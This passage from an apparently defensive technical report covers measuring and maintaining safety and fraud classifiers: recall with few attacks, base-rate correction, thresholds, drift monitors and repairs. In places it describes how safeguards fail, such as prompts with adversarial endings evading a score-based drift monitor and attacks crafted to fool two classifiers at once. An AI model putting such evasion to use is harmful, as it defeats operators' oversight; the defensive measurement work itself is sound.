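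Overall recall on the present mix can also understate an improvement. If synthetic examples raise recall on scams from 10% to 50%, overall recall rises by only two points with the present mix but by 24 points with the later mix. The bank might not notice a two-point rise in a test, so a builder who judged the synthetic examples by overall recall today would probably discard them.

Each attack family's share is hard to know, especially from the classifier's own alarms. Scams are 5% of attacks in the present mix but only 0.5% of those the classifier catches. In the later mix, they are 60% of attacks but would still be less than 14% of its catches. The bank needs another source for the shares, such as customer complaints or a random sample of payments the classifier let through. It can then calculate recall for several plausible mixes, including one in which most attackers use the family with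 the lowest recall.

### How little a few real attacks can prove

A classifier that catches all 30 of the real attacks in a test may still miss almost one in ten. If its true miss rate is m and the attacks are independent, the chance of catching all of them is (1 − m)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. With a miss rate any higher than that, a perfect score would be a less than one-in-twenty event. For other numbers of attacks, with no misses:

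| Real attacks tested | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger numbers of attacks, the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks. A single miss among the 30 attacks raises the limit to about 15%. If the 30 are spread evenly over five families, the limit for each family is 39% even with a perfect score, because each family has only six attacks.

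Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If three gangs carried out ten attacks each, and each gang used its own single method throughout, the test effectively contains three attacks, and the limit is 63%. The Gray Swan conversations in Alfano and colleagues' test are a less extreme case. The published rates imply that 374 of them were harmful, and the probe caught 77.0% of these at the stricter setting. If the conversations were independent, the standard error would be about 2 points. Alfano and colleagues resampled related conversations together and got 6 points, the standard error expected from about 50 independent conversations.

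Harmless cases are so plentiful that builders can measure false alarms far more precisely than missed attacks. One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues compared with their probe flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which puts its false-positive rate on such sessions below about 0.12%. A safety team is unlikely to find that many independent real attacks of one kind. Synthetic attacks can't fill that gap, because even ten thousand of them would give a very precise estimate of recall only on the generator's output.

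### Are red-team attacks a fair substitute?

Red-team attacks are the obvious way to enlarge the test. Unlike a fixed collection of attacks, the people or programs behind them are trying to win and can change tactics when one fails. They also find forms of attack that the builders never considered, as they did with Anthropic's first classifiers. In the results by source above, the probe's recall on deployment data was closer to its recall on Gray Swan's attacks than to its recall on the synthetic campaign, at both settings. With a standard error of 6 points, this is encouraging but not conclusive.

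But testers have different aims from attackers. A bounty hunter gets a list of forbidden questions and a prize for getting the model to answer them. A criminal usually wants something finished, such as a working phishing site, and may split the job into ordinary requests spread over weeks. Many red-team collections also concentrate on whatever the contest rewarded. All 10,000 prompts in Mosscap try to extract the same password under the same instructions, which is why a probe can recognise the collection so easily. A company that tests only on contest attacks would not learn whether its classifier catches cases like the Moscow design bureau's price quotes.

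Whether the red team attacked the classifier itself also matters. Alfano and colleagues used 15,507 recorded attempts that Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, had made on a model without their probe. Of these, 1,282 had succeeded. When the successful attempts were replayed with the probe at its looser setting, all but 87 triggered an alarm, which cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But Shade could not adapt to those alarms. An attacker who kept getting blocked could concentrate on the kinds of attempts that got through, and at least one successful attempt evaded the probe for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. Gray Swan had also supplied some of the training data, so the attacks did not come from a fully independent source.

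Red-team attacks can show how well the classifier catches a given method, including one that no real attacker has used yet, as long as the testers pursue the goal the way an attacker would. They can't show how common the method is among real attacks, because the organisers chose what to test. Builders should therefore report recall on red-team attacks separately from recall on real ones. If they pool 30 real attacks with 3,000 from a contest, the classifier could miss every real attack and still have 99% recall.

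## Setting the alarm threshold for real traffic

After a classifier passes its tests, someone still has to decide which scores raise an alarm. The usual default of 0.5 rarely suits a harm classifier. Builders who add synthetic attacks often balance the training data evenly between attacks and harmless cases, and the resulting model scores every case as if attacks were as common as harmless use.

### Correcting a score for the real base rate

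Let π be the share of attacks among all cases, and let x be everything the classifier reads about one case. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the case is an attack are

P(attack | x) / P(harmless | x) = [P(x | attack) / P(x | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often such a case occurs among attacks than among harmless cases. The second bracket holds the odds before anyone has looked at the case. Rebalancing the training data should change only the second bracket. If a model learned to give the score p at a training base rate πₜ, its builders can therefore divide out the old odds and multiply by the real ones:

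real odds = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − πₜ) / πₜ] × [π / (1 − π)].

With balanced training data, the middle bracket equals 1. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which is correct for the balanced data, where 99% of cases with that score were attacks. If one real case in 10,000 is an attack, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999 and the probability is 99/10,098, or about 1%. A real case would need a score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being an attack.

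The formula also covers builders who kept every attack but only one harmless case in 50. They divide the model's odds by 50.

The correction never changes the order of the cases, so an operator who only wants the 200 most suspicious conversations of the day doesn't need it. It matters when someone reads the score as a probability or weighs it against the consequences of a wrong decision.

### What synthetic attacks do to the correction

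The formula assumes that real attacks and harmless requests look like the ones in the training data. Synthetic attacks can break this assumption. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 50% of the attacks that a language model wrote, 5% of real attacks and 0.1% of harmless requests. The classifier learns a likelihood ratio of 500 for the phrase, but the true ratio is 50. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the corrected probability that a request with the phrase is an attack is 4.8%, while the true probability is 0.5%.

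The classifier rates requests without the phrase about half as suspicious as it should, because only half of the synthetic attacks lack the phrase, compared with 95% of the real ones. Since it overrates requests that contain the phrase, no single correction factor can fix both errors.

Synthetic harmless examples cause the same problem. Generating thousands of harmless chemistry questions from a constitution improves the classifier, but it also makes such questions far more common in training than in real traffic.

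### How much rebalancing distorts the probabilities

A classifier is well calibrated if about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% probability turn out to be attacks. Medical researchers have studied calibration closely because doctors tell patients these probabilities. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) summarises two simulation studies. Van den Goorbergh and co-authors (2022) found that logistic regression strongly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome after SMOTE, duplication or undersampling (discarding common cases), and ranked cases no better. Moving the threshold gave the same gain in recall as resampling. Carriero and co-authors (2025) extended this work to several machine-learning methods and found that models trained on the original data always had equal or better calibration than models trained on resampled data.

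Andersen and colleagues then tried the three methods on ten real clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. The typical change in AUC was 0.01 or less, and none of the methods improved it overall. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, typically worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. A model for undiagnosed diabetes had an AUC of 0.83 with or without undersampling, but undersampling raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184.

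Their results also make it possible to check the base-rate formula. They report a calibration intercept, roughly the shift in log-odds that would make the predictions right on average. For a model trained on balanced data, the formula predicts an intercept of ln(π / (1 − π)). The table compares this with the measured intercepts for five models that were close to zero before rebalancing:

| Task and model | Predicted by formula | After undersampling | After SMOTE |
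|---|---|---|---|
| High ketones, logistic regression | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.27 |
| High ketones, TabPFN | −1.29 | −1.31 | 0.02 |
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

The formula predicts the effect of undersampling well for every model. It predicts the effect of SMOTE for logistic regression but not for the flexible models, whose scores shifted much less than the formula predicts. A flexible model can probably fit narrow regions around the synthetic points, so those points raise its scores for other cases only a little. Applying the full correction to a flexible model trained with SMOTE would make its probabilities far too low.

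That would explain a puzzling result from another study. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained random forests and boosted trees on five public data sets. Liu sorted the predictions into ten bands, compared the average prediction in each band with the observed share of rare cases, and averaged the gaps to get a calibration error:

| Training data | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
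| Unchanged | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Duplication | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

SMOTE did little damage to calibration, but undersampling did a lot. When Liu applied the base-rate formula to boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the average calibration error stayed about the same (0.090 before the correction, 0.096 after), and on one data set it more than doubled. Liu suggests that SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like, which violates the formula's assumption. Overcorrection, as in the clinical table, would also explain the result. The formula also can't fix the poor calibration that the boosted trees had before any rebalancing, when their error was already 0.082.

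The study's worst figure comes from a data set with only 34 rare cases, where undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because a control model trained on 50 cases did equally badly. But the control's training set was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a small sample from that of a changed base rate.

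### Is recalibration enough?

Recalibration means fitting a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, using labelled cases that the model did not train on. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down. In Liu's tests, each method lowered the SMOTE models' error below that of the untreated models, but Carriero and co-authors found that standard recalibration could not fully undo the harm from rebalancing.

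Both findings can be right. Either curve can correct probabilities that are consistently too high, which is most of what undersampling causes, but it can't reorder two cases that the classifier has ranked wrongly, as in the example with the phrase. Liu's calibration error wouldn't reveal this problem, because it only compares averages within each band.

Liu's comparison also omits the most useful alternative, an untreated model recalibrated the same way, so we can't tell whether that would have done as well as recalibrated SMOTE. The reported drop in AUC, 0.002, is relative to untreated models. Relative to SMOTE without recalibration, Platt scaling lowered AUC by 0.019, which erased SMOTE's entire advantage. For someone who needs probabilities, training on the original mix and recalibrating if necessary looks safer.

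Recalibrating a harm classifier takes real attacks away from training. Liu set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration, which would be three attacks out of ten. Attacks may also be much rarer than the outcomes in the two 2026 studies, the rarest of which made up between 1% and 2% of cases. If 1 case in 10,000 is an attack, a model that gives every case a probability of zero has a calibration error of only 0.0001. Builders should therefore check the highest score bands separately instead of relying on the average.

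### Choosing a threshold from a false-alarm budget

An operator can avoid most of these problems by not using probabilities at all. Suppose a chat service has a million conversations a day and enough reviewers to deal with 200 false alarms. The operator can then choose the threshold as follows:

1. Convert the budget into a false-positive rate. Here it is 200 in a million, or 0.02%.
2. Score a large sample of recent real traffic that played no part in training, say 500,000 conversations.
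3. Read the highest-scoring conversations and take out the real attacks. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the sample contains about 50. That is a negligible share of the whole sample, but it could be a third of the top 150.
4. Set the threshold just below the score of the 100th remaining conversation, because 100 out of 500,000 is 0.02%.
5. Apply this threshold to real attacks held out from training, and count how many it catches.

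The sample has to be large. A count of 100 false alarms varies by about 10 from chance alone, so the true daily average could easily be between 160 and 240. With a sample of 10,000 conversations, the budget would be two false alarms, and the threshold would depend on whichever two odd conversations happened to be in the sample.

The harmless traffic used to set the threshold also has to come from the service where the classifier will run. Alfano and colleagues' probe had its thresholds set on one mixture of harmless conversations, and it flagged far more conversations than intended from one source and far fewer from another. Even when the overall rate is right, a few users can be wrongly flagged often, as chemists were by Anthropic's classifiers, so it's worth counting false alarms by type of user too.

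If recall in the fifth step is too low, the operator needs a bigger budget or a better classifier. Lowering the threshold until the classifier catches the held-out attacks would spoil them as a test.

### Estimating recall from unlabelled traffic

Held-out attacks are mostly ones that somebody has already noticed. To learn what the classifier misses in current traffic, reviewers have to read some conversations that it did not flag. A plain random sample is hopeless when attacks are this rare, so they divide the traffic into score bands and sample the higher bands more heavily. Each attack they find then stands for as many attacks as the band's sampling rate implies. Here is an invented example with a million conversations and a threshold of 0.9:

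| Score | Conversations | Reviewed | Attacks found | Estimated attacks | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 9,000 | 900 | 3 | 30 | about 77 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 90,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | about 270 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | about 2,700 |

In the second band, reviewers read one conversation in ten, so the three attacks they found represent an estimated 30. The estimated total is 90 attacks, of which the classifier flagged 60, so recall is about 67%. Reviewers read 2,900 conversations below the threshold. A plain random sample of that size would have contained a quarter of an attack on average.

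The last column is much less reassuring, because finding no attacks among 1,000 conversations in the lowest band is consistent with as many as 2,700 attacks in the whole band, which would put recall at about 2%. Lowering that limit to 30 attacks would require reviewing about 90,000 conversations and finding no attacks. Reviewers would also have to be nearly perfect, because mistaking a single harmless conversation for an attack in the sample of 1,000 would add 900 attacks to the estimate.

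So sampling by score band measures near misses well but blind spots badly, because attacks in a blind spot get low scores. Evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier's score can help measure blind spots. If users or outside investigators report 40 attacks and the classifier had flagged 20 of them, its recall on the kinds of attacks people report is about 50%. A language model with different training can also search the lowest band for conversations worth reading. Any attacks it finds show that a blind spot exists, but reviewers can estimate its size only if they also record each conversation's chance of selection.

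### Adding a second check

The first section's example had a million conversations, ten attacks, 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Now suppose that a slower and more careful classifier rereads everything the first one flags. It confirms 90% of the attacks and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms:

| | Attacks | Harmless cases | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
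| Flagged by the first classifier | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the second | 8.1 | about 20 | 29% |

With a false-positive rate of 2%, the second classifier isn't especially accurate and would produce 20,000 false alarms on the full traffic. It does well here because the first classifier has raised the base rate about 900-fold. Adding it lowers overall recall from 90% to 81%.

An operator can recover some recall by lowering the first classifier's threshold, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. If this raises the first classifier's recall to 99% and its false-positive rate to 1%, the second classifier has to process 10,000 conversations. Overall recall becomes 89% and precision about 4%.

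These figures assume that the second classifier makes different mistakes from the first. If both tend to flag the same harmless cases, the second might confirm half of the false alarms, and precision in the table would be 1.6% instead of 29%. A second check is therefore most useful when it uses information the first did not have, such as the whole conversation or the account's history. OpenAI uses two stages partly to save computing time. According to its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, small, fast classifiers select which content the slower Safety Reasoner model assesses.

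### Precision in tests and on real platforms

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document about a model's training and performance, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of such images in the United States, let OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on protected data from past cases. Even with these real examples, the base-rate problem remains. As with the gambling-harm detector in the first section, a test set with a large share of abusive images makes precision look far better than it will be on a platform where they are rare. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a launch partner that makes free safety tools, notes that the card explains why precision on a held-out test set can look very different on real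 traffic. It adds that organisations need this information to set thresholds and plan for human review.

OpenAI also estimated performance on images users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, and that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. The second result follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes precision about 1.9 times as high. Neither figure is enough to calculate the precision itself.

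Early users of the classifier got quite different results. At the company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, and at invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two companies counted different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. But even if both had counted confirmed images at the same threshold, a base rate about eight times higher at one company would be enough to raise precision from 25% to 72%. A platform that adopts somebody else's classifier therefore has to measure precision on its own traffic.

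Recall can also vary between racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test set resembles real images, a single threshold leaves Black children less protected. If many of the missed images score just below the current threshold, lowering it would narrow the gap but cause more false alarms. If they score far below it, only better training data will help. Other developers don't publish such figures, so we don't know whether their classifiers do better.

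### The costs of missed attacks and blocked users

A false-alarm budget reflects what the operator can afford, which may not be what the harm justifies. If a missed attack costs M and wrongly blocking a harmless user costs B, then blocking a case with probability p of being an attack is worthwhile when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × B, that is, when

p > B / (B + M).

Here p has to be a real probability, so the base-rate correction matters again. The table gives the lowest score worth blocking when attacks are 1 in 10,000 and the model learned from balanced data that satisfied the formula's assumption:

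| Cost of a missed attack, in blocked users | Real probability needed | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.50 |

Leaving the threshold at 0.5 therefore treats one missed attack as equal in harm to 10,000 blocked users. A missed biological weapon attack may be worse than that, but a missed spam message is far less harmful.

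Missing a fraudulent payment costs roughly the amount of the payment, so a single threshold would be wrong for most payments. If refusing an honest customer costs the bank $5 in lost business and phone calls, the bank should refuse a $900 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 0.6%, but a $20 payment only when the chance exceeds 20%.

Nobody can convincingly quantify the harm of missing a request for help with a weapon, but an operator can work out how the present threshold weighs missed attacks against false alarms by looking at the cases just below it. In the score-band example, the band from 0.5 to 0.9 held about 30 attacks among 9,000 conversations. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch those 30 and raise about 299 false alarms for each. An operator who leaves the threshold unchanged is treating a missed attack as less harmful than 299 false alarms, and can ask whether that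 seems right. Precision among all flagged conversations, 6% in the example, would be the wrong figure to use because it includes the easy cases that any threshold would catch.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Sending a conversation to a reviewer takes a few minutes, while closing an account can make someone lose their work, so each response should have its own threshold. Newsroom America reports that when ChatGPT flags an attempt to find child-abuse material, OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Starting with a short pause makes the first false alarm less harmful. But repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because a harmless user whose work resembles an attack will set off the same false alarm repeatedly. Someone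 should therefore read the conversations before the harshest penalties apply.

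## Keeping the classifier current as attackers change

A threshold chosen on last month's traffic and a recall estimate from last year's attacks go out of date. Builders can retrain the classifier, but they need labels for recent attacks. Those labels often arrive late, and many cover only cases the classifier had already flagged.

### What changes, and which error rate moves

Harmless behaviour changes all the time. People shop differently in December, and developers keep adding features to their apps. Suppose an operator has set the threshold to produce 200 false alarms a day among a million conversations. A popular new coding tool then starts sending requests unlike any in the training data, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.02% to 0.05%, so reviewers get 500 false alarms a day. Recall stays the same at first because the attacks haven't changed, but it falls when the operator raises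 the threshold to get back to 200.

Attackers also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. A new payment app gives thieves new accounts to rob, and a more capable AI model attracts criminals whose requests earlier models couldn't fulfill. Recall may rise or fall, depending on how closely the new attacks resemble the training examples. The false-positive rate stays the same, but precision changes if attacks become more or less common.

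When attackers change tactics because the classifier blocks them, recall nearly always falls. They repeat whatever gets through and drop the rest, like the thieves in the earlier example who switched from stolen cards to scams. Retraining the classifier to catch the new attacks can also cause false alarms. *DRMD* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, reports that malware adapts to look more like harmless apps. Retraining on such malware tends to raise the scores of the harmless apps it imitates.

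Operators can't tell from a drop in alarms whether attackers have given up or found a way past the classifier.

### How a fraud classifier chooses its own training data

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how labels reach a working fraud detector. The classifier scores every authorised payment. Investigators phone the holders of the cards with the riskiest payments and record whether each recent payment was genuine. In the experiments they could check 100 cards a day, out of about 185,000 payments. The other payments stay unlabelled until a cardholder disputes a charge. If nobody does so within a set time, the bank counts the payment as genuine.

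The classifier helps to choose its next training set, because investigators check the payments it ranks as riskiest. Suppose that 40 payments a day belong to a new scam. Two of them rank among the riskiest, and investigators confirm both as fraud. Investigations are the only fresh source of labels, so the other 38 have no fraud label yet. Over the next few weeks, 18 more victims dispute the charge. The remaining 20 never notice, so their payments enter the training data as genuine. Even if no honest payment resembles this scam, a classifier that learns the labels perfectly will give it a fraud probability of only 50%.

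The obvious approach is to pool all the labels and train on them together, but the delayed labels then swamp the few recent ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one random forest on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, and averaged their fraud probabilities:

P(fraud | x) = α · P_investigated(fraud | x) + (1 − α) · P_delayed(fraud | x),

with α = 0.5. They tried adjusting α from day to day, but it hardly helped.

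They tested this on more than 75 million online payments from two periods, assuming that the delayed labels took a week to arrive:

| Labels used for training | Precision, 2013–14 | Precision, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed only | 50% | 57% | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled | 54% | 61% | 0.91 |
| Every payment of the past week (impossible in practice) | 58% | 63% | 0.96 |
| Investigators' only | 73% | 73% | 0.87 |
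| Two classifiers, averaged | 75% | 77% | 0.94 |

Averaging the two classifiers gave much better precision than pooling the labels. It also gave better precision than a hypothetical classifier that had a label for every recent payment. That classifier had the best AUC, so it was the best at ranking all payments, but investigators only look at the top of the list. A forest trained on their decisions learns to separate frauds from honest payments that merely look suspicious, which is the distinction that matters at the top of the list.

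Part of the gain may come from repeat victims in the historical data. A real bank blocks a card as soon as it confirms a fraud, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues left the card's later frauds in the data because removing them would have left too few frauds. They deleted the card numbers but kept features such as the cardholder's average spending. A forest trained on yesterday's confirmed frauds could therefore recognise some of the same victims today.

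Updating on delayed labels alone achieved surprisingly little. In a test with a 15-day delay, 24% of the cards flagged in 2014–15 were fraudulent, against 23% for a classifier that was never updated and 38% for the averaged pair. (One sentence of the paper has the never-updated classifier doing better, but its own results show the opposite.)

A standard correction for selective labels made things worse. Importance weighting gives each training case the weight

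w = P(selected) / P(selected | x, y),

so that cases with a high chance of selection count for less. Here the investigators select payments because they look like fraud, so the correction gives the least weight to the likeliest frauds. Precision fell from 73% to 68% in one period and to 59% in the other, though the test used a different type of random forest, which may explain some of the drop.

Neither forest can learn about a fraud that no investigator checks and no victim reports. Active learning, in which the builders choose the most informative cases to label, could in principle help. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think investigators would ignore requests to check these cases, since each check on a probably honest payment replaces one on a likely fraud. Five random checks a day would find only about one fraud every twelve weeks, because just 0.24% of payments are fraudulent. Sampling by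 score band, as in the previous section, would make better use of those five checks.

### Testing in date order

A random split hides the effect of change, because it lets a classifier train on attacks from after the period in which it is tested. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. These are the F1 scores:

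| How the apps were split | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with all three years mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless apps and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of similar programs, and randomly splitting the data into training and test sets puts at least one member of almost every family in the training set. In real use, new families keep appearing. Recall suffered most, averaging 48% for DREBIN and 20% for MaMaDroid over the two test years, while precision stayed above 70% for both.

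Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Within each test period, the harmless and malicious examples must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by which Android functions they call.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use.

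Breaking the last rule can hide nearly all of a detector's decay. With 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.96 even when tested on newer apps than it was trained on, but a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test. Of the three detectors in the study, MaMaDroid had the best published score, up to 0.99, yet it decayed fastest. A neural network held up best, with an average F1 of 0.64.

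No company would leave a detector unchanged for two years, so Pendlebury and colleagues also tried updating the detectors every month. Retraining DREBIN on all 71,988 new apps raised its average F1 from 0.58 to 0.82. Active learning, which labels only the apps the classifier is least certain about, achieved more than half of that gain with 709 apps, 1% of the total. Labelling 5% of the apps raised F1 to 0.78. Needing fewer labels matters because labelling takes so much work. *DRMD* cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day are submitted to Google's store and that an average company can review about 80 a day by hand.

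These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The labels came from antivirus programs, whose verdicts take about a year to settle, so a company retraining every month would have had less accurate labels. Choosing uncertain cases also misses malware that the classifier rates as harmless with high confidence. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, still found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

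Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in newer data in *McNdroid*. They assembled what they believe is the largest long-run collection of Android malware with several types of information about each app, and detectors got clearly worse as the gap between training and test dates grew. Combining the types of information worked better over long gaps than using the best single type, but the types agreed with each other less and less.

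Synthetic examples make date order harder to enforce. A variant of a known attack should carry the original's date, which is easy to record. An example written by a language model effectively dates from the end of that model's training data. If builders use a 2026 model to write training examples and then test the classifier on attacks from 2024, the model's training data may include public reports of those attacks. To rule this out, builders have to test on attacks that appeared after the model's training data ended.

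### Detecting drift without labels

Labels take time to collect, so operators want a warning when the classifier meets something unfamiliar. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) does this for individual decisions. When a detector classifies an app as malware, Transcend measures how different the app is from known malware. It also measures how different each known malicious app is from the rest. The new app's p-value is the fraction of known malicious apps that are at least as different as it is, so if 2 out of 100 are, the p-value is 0.02. If the p-value is below a threshold set for that class, the system flags the decision as unreliable and leaves it to a person. A growing number of flagged decisions is a sign of drift.

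Pendlebury and colleagues tried a simpler version that set aside decisions with low predicted probabilities. DREBIN's average F1 on the remaining apps rose from 0.58 to 0.72, but someone would have had to inspect 10,283 apps. This method doesn't catch mistakes made with high confidence, and MaMaDroid's average F1 fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

Other monitors look for a change in the whole stream. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on four safety classifiers. It compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

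D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.5 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit that streams without any change seldom reach.

Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of another kind, such as reworded harmful requests or known jailbreaks. Leong tested 800 combinations of classifier, type of change, window size and random order. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream with no switch. With the shorter window, it detected the switch after about 40 prompts on average.

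But the switch was mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones. A perfect classifier would have given the new prompts high scores and set off the monitor too. The result therefore shows, as Leong acknowledges, that the monitor detects an influx of harmful prompts. It doesn't show that the monitor detects a classifier getting worse. Some of the prompts were also faulty because the test cut every text to 1,000 characters. This left only harmless text in two thirds of the group that hid harmful passages in long texts.

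Real attacks make up a small share of traffic, so they are hard to detect by monitoring all of the classifier's scores. In a simulation with one classifier, the monitor detected attacks 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of the traffic. A method that adds up small deviations detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. Both shares are far above the base rates in this report. If attacks double from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 2 in 10,000, the cumulative distributions of scores before and after can differ by at most 0.0001 at any point. Distinguishing that difference from chance would take a window of nearly 200 million conversations. Monitoring all the scores will therefore mostly detect changes in harmless traffic, which still helps show when to reset the threshold.

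A drift monitor can flag ordinary variety as drift. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included computer code and creative writing, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The monitor's most serious failure was on attacks that had fooled the classifier. Leong tested it on 22 harmful prompts with computer-generated endings that had lowered their scores to almost zero, and it missed them in 38 of 40 runs. It failed because it uses only the classifier's scores, which the attack had made look harmless. The 40 runs reused the same 22 prompts, so they are weak evidence of the exact miss rate, but the same weakness should affect any monitor that relies on the scores alone.

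A second classifier can help if the attacker hasn't targeted it. In a larger set of 49 such prompts, Leong raised an alarm whenever two classifiers disagreed strongly. Pairing the targeted classifier with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 37 of them, and pairing it with another moderation model caught 46. But an attacker with full access to both classifiers can target both, and in a small test on related models, this got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged.

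### Repairing the classifier after a new attack

Drift monitors at best tell the operator that something is wrong. The repair still starts with an actual attack:

1. Find a case that got through, from a user's report, an investigation, a red team or a sample of unflagged traffic.
2. Have a person label it and work out how it got through. If the evidence lies outside what the classifier reads, no amount of retraining will help.
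3. Generate variants that keep the attack's method but change the wording, topic or amounts, and harmless examples that resemble them.
4. Retrain on the old and new examples together, and set the threshold again, because the scores will have shifted.
5. Compare the old and new classifiers on every earlier attack family at the same false-positive rate.

The last step is to test the updated classifier on old synthetic attacks. A sudden drop in its score shows that the update has made it worse at detecting attacks it used to catch. Builders rarely have enough real attacks to notice a small loss on one type of attack, but they can keep thousands of synthetic ones.

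*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an active-learning loop that OpenAI used to find rare categories of harmful text for its moderation classifier. OpenAI picked some texts from real traffic at random, some because the current classifier scored them highly, and some because the classifier was uncertain about them, then had people label them. In rare categories, this found up to 22 times as many harmful texts as random sampling. Like sampling by score band, though, it finds harmful texts that the classifier narrowly misses much more easily than those it confidently scores as harmless.

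*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) focused on the third step. The researchers gave a language model one observed example of each jailbreak strategy, had it write many similar ones, and fine-tuned a classifier on them. This cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar variants by a factor of more than 15. Unlike adversarial training, which looks for variants that fool the classifier, this method starts from an attack that somebody has already used.

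The experiment began after someone had already noticed the first example, and noticing it is often the slowest part. The experiment's attackers also didn't respond to the repair, whereas a real attacker would try something else the next day. Generating many examples from one original copies any mistake in its label, so a person should check the original carefully. Developers should test the repair on a later real attack of the same type, from a different attacker if possible.

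Developers now work from several sources at once. Anthropic says it used what it learned from each operation in its September 2026 collection to strengthen its safeguards. If a classifier's training examples are generated from a constitution, developers can also add a new attack method to the constitution and regenerate the examples. Anthropic did this with new harmless uses when it revised its biology classifier. The main limit is still finding the first case of a new attack, and language models have started to help with that.

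### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

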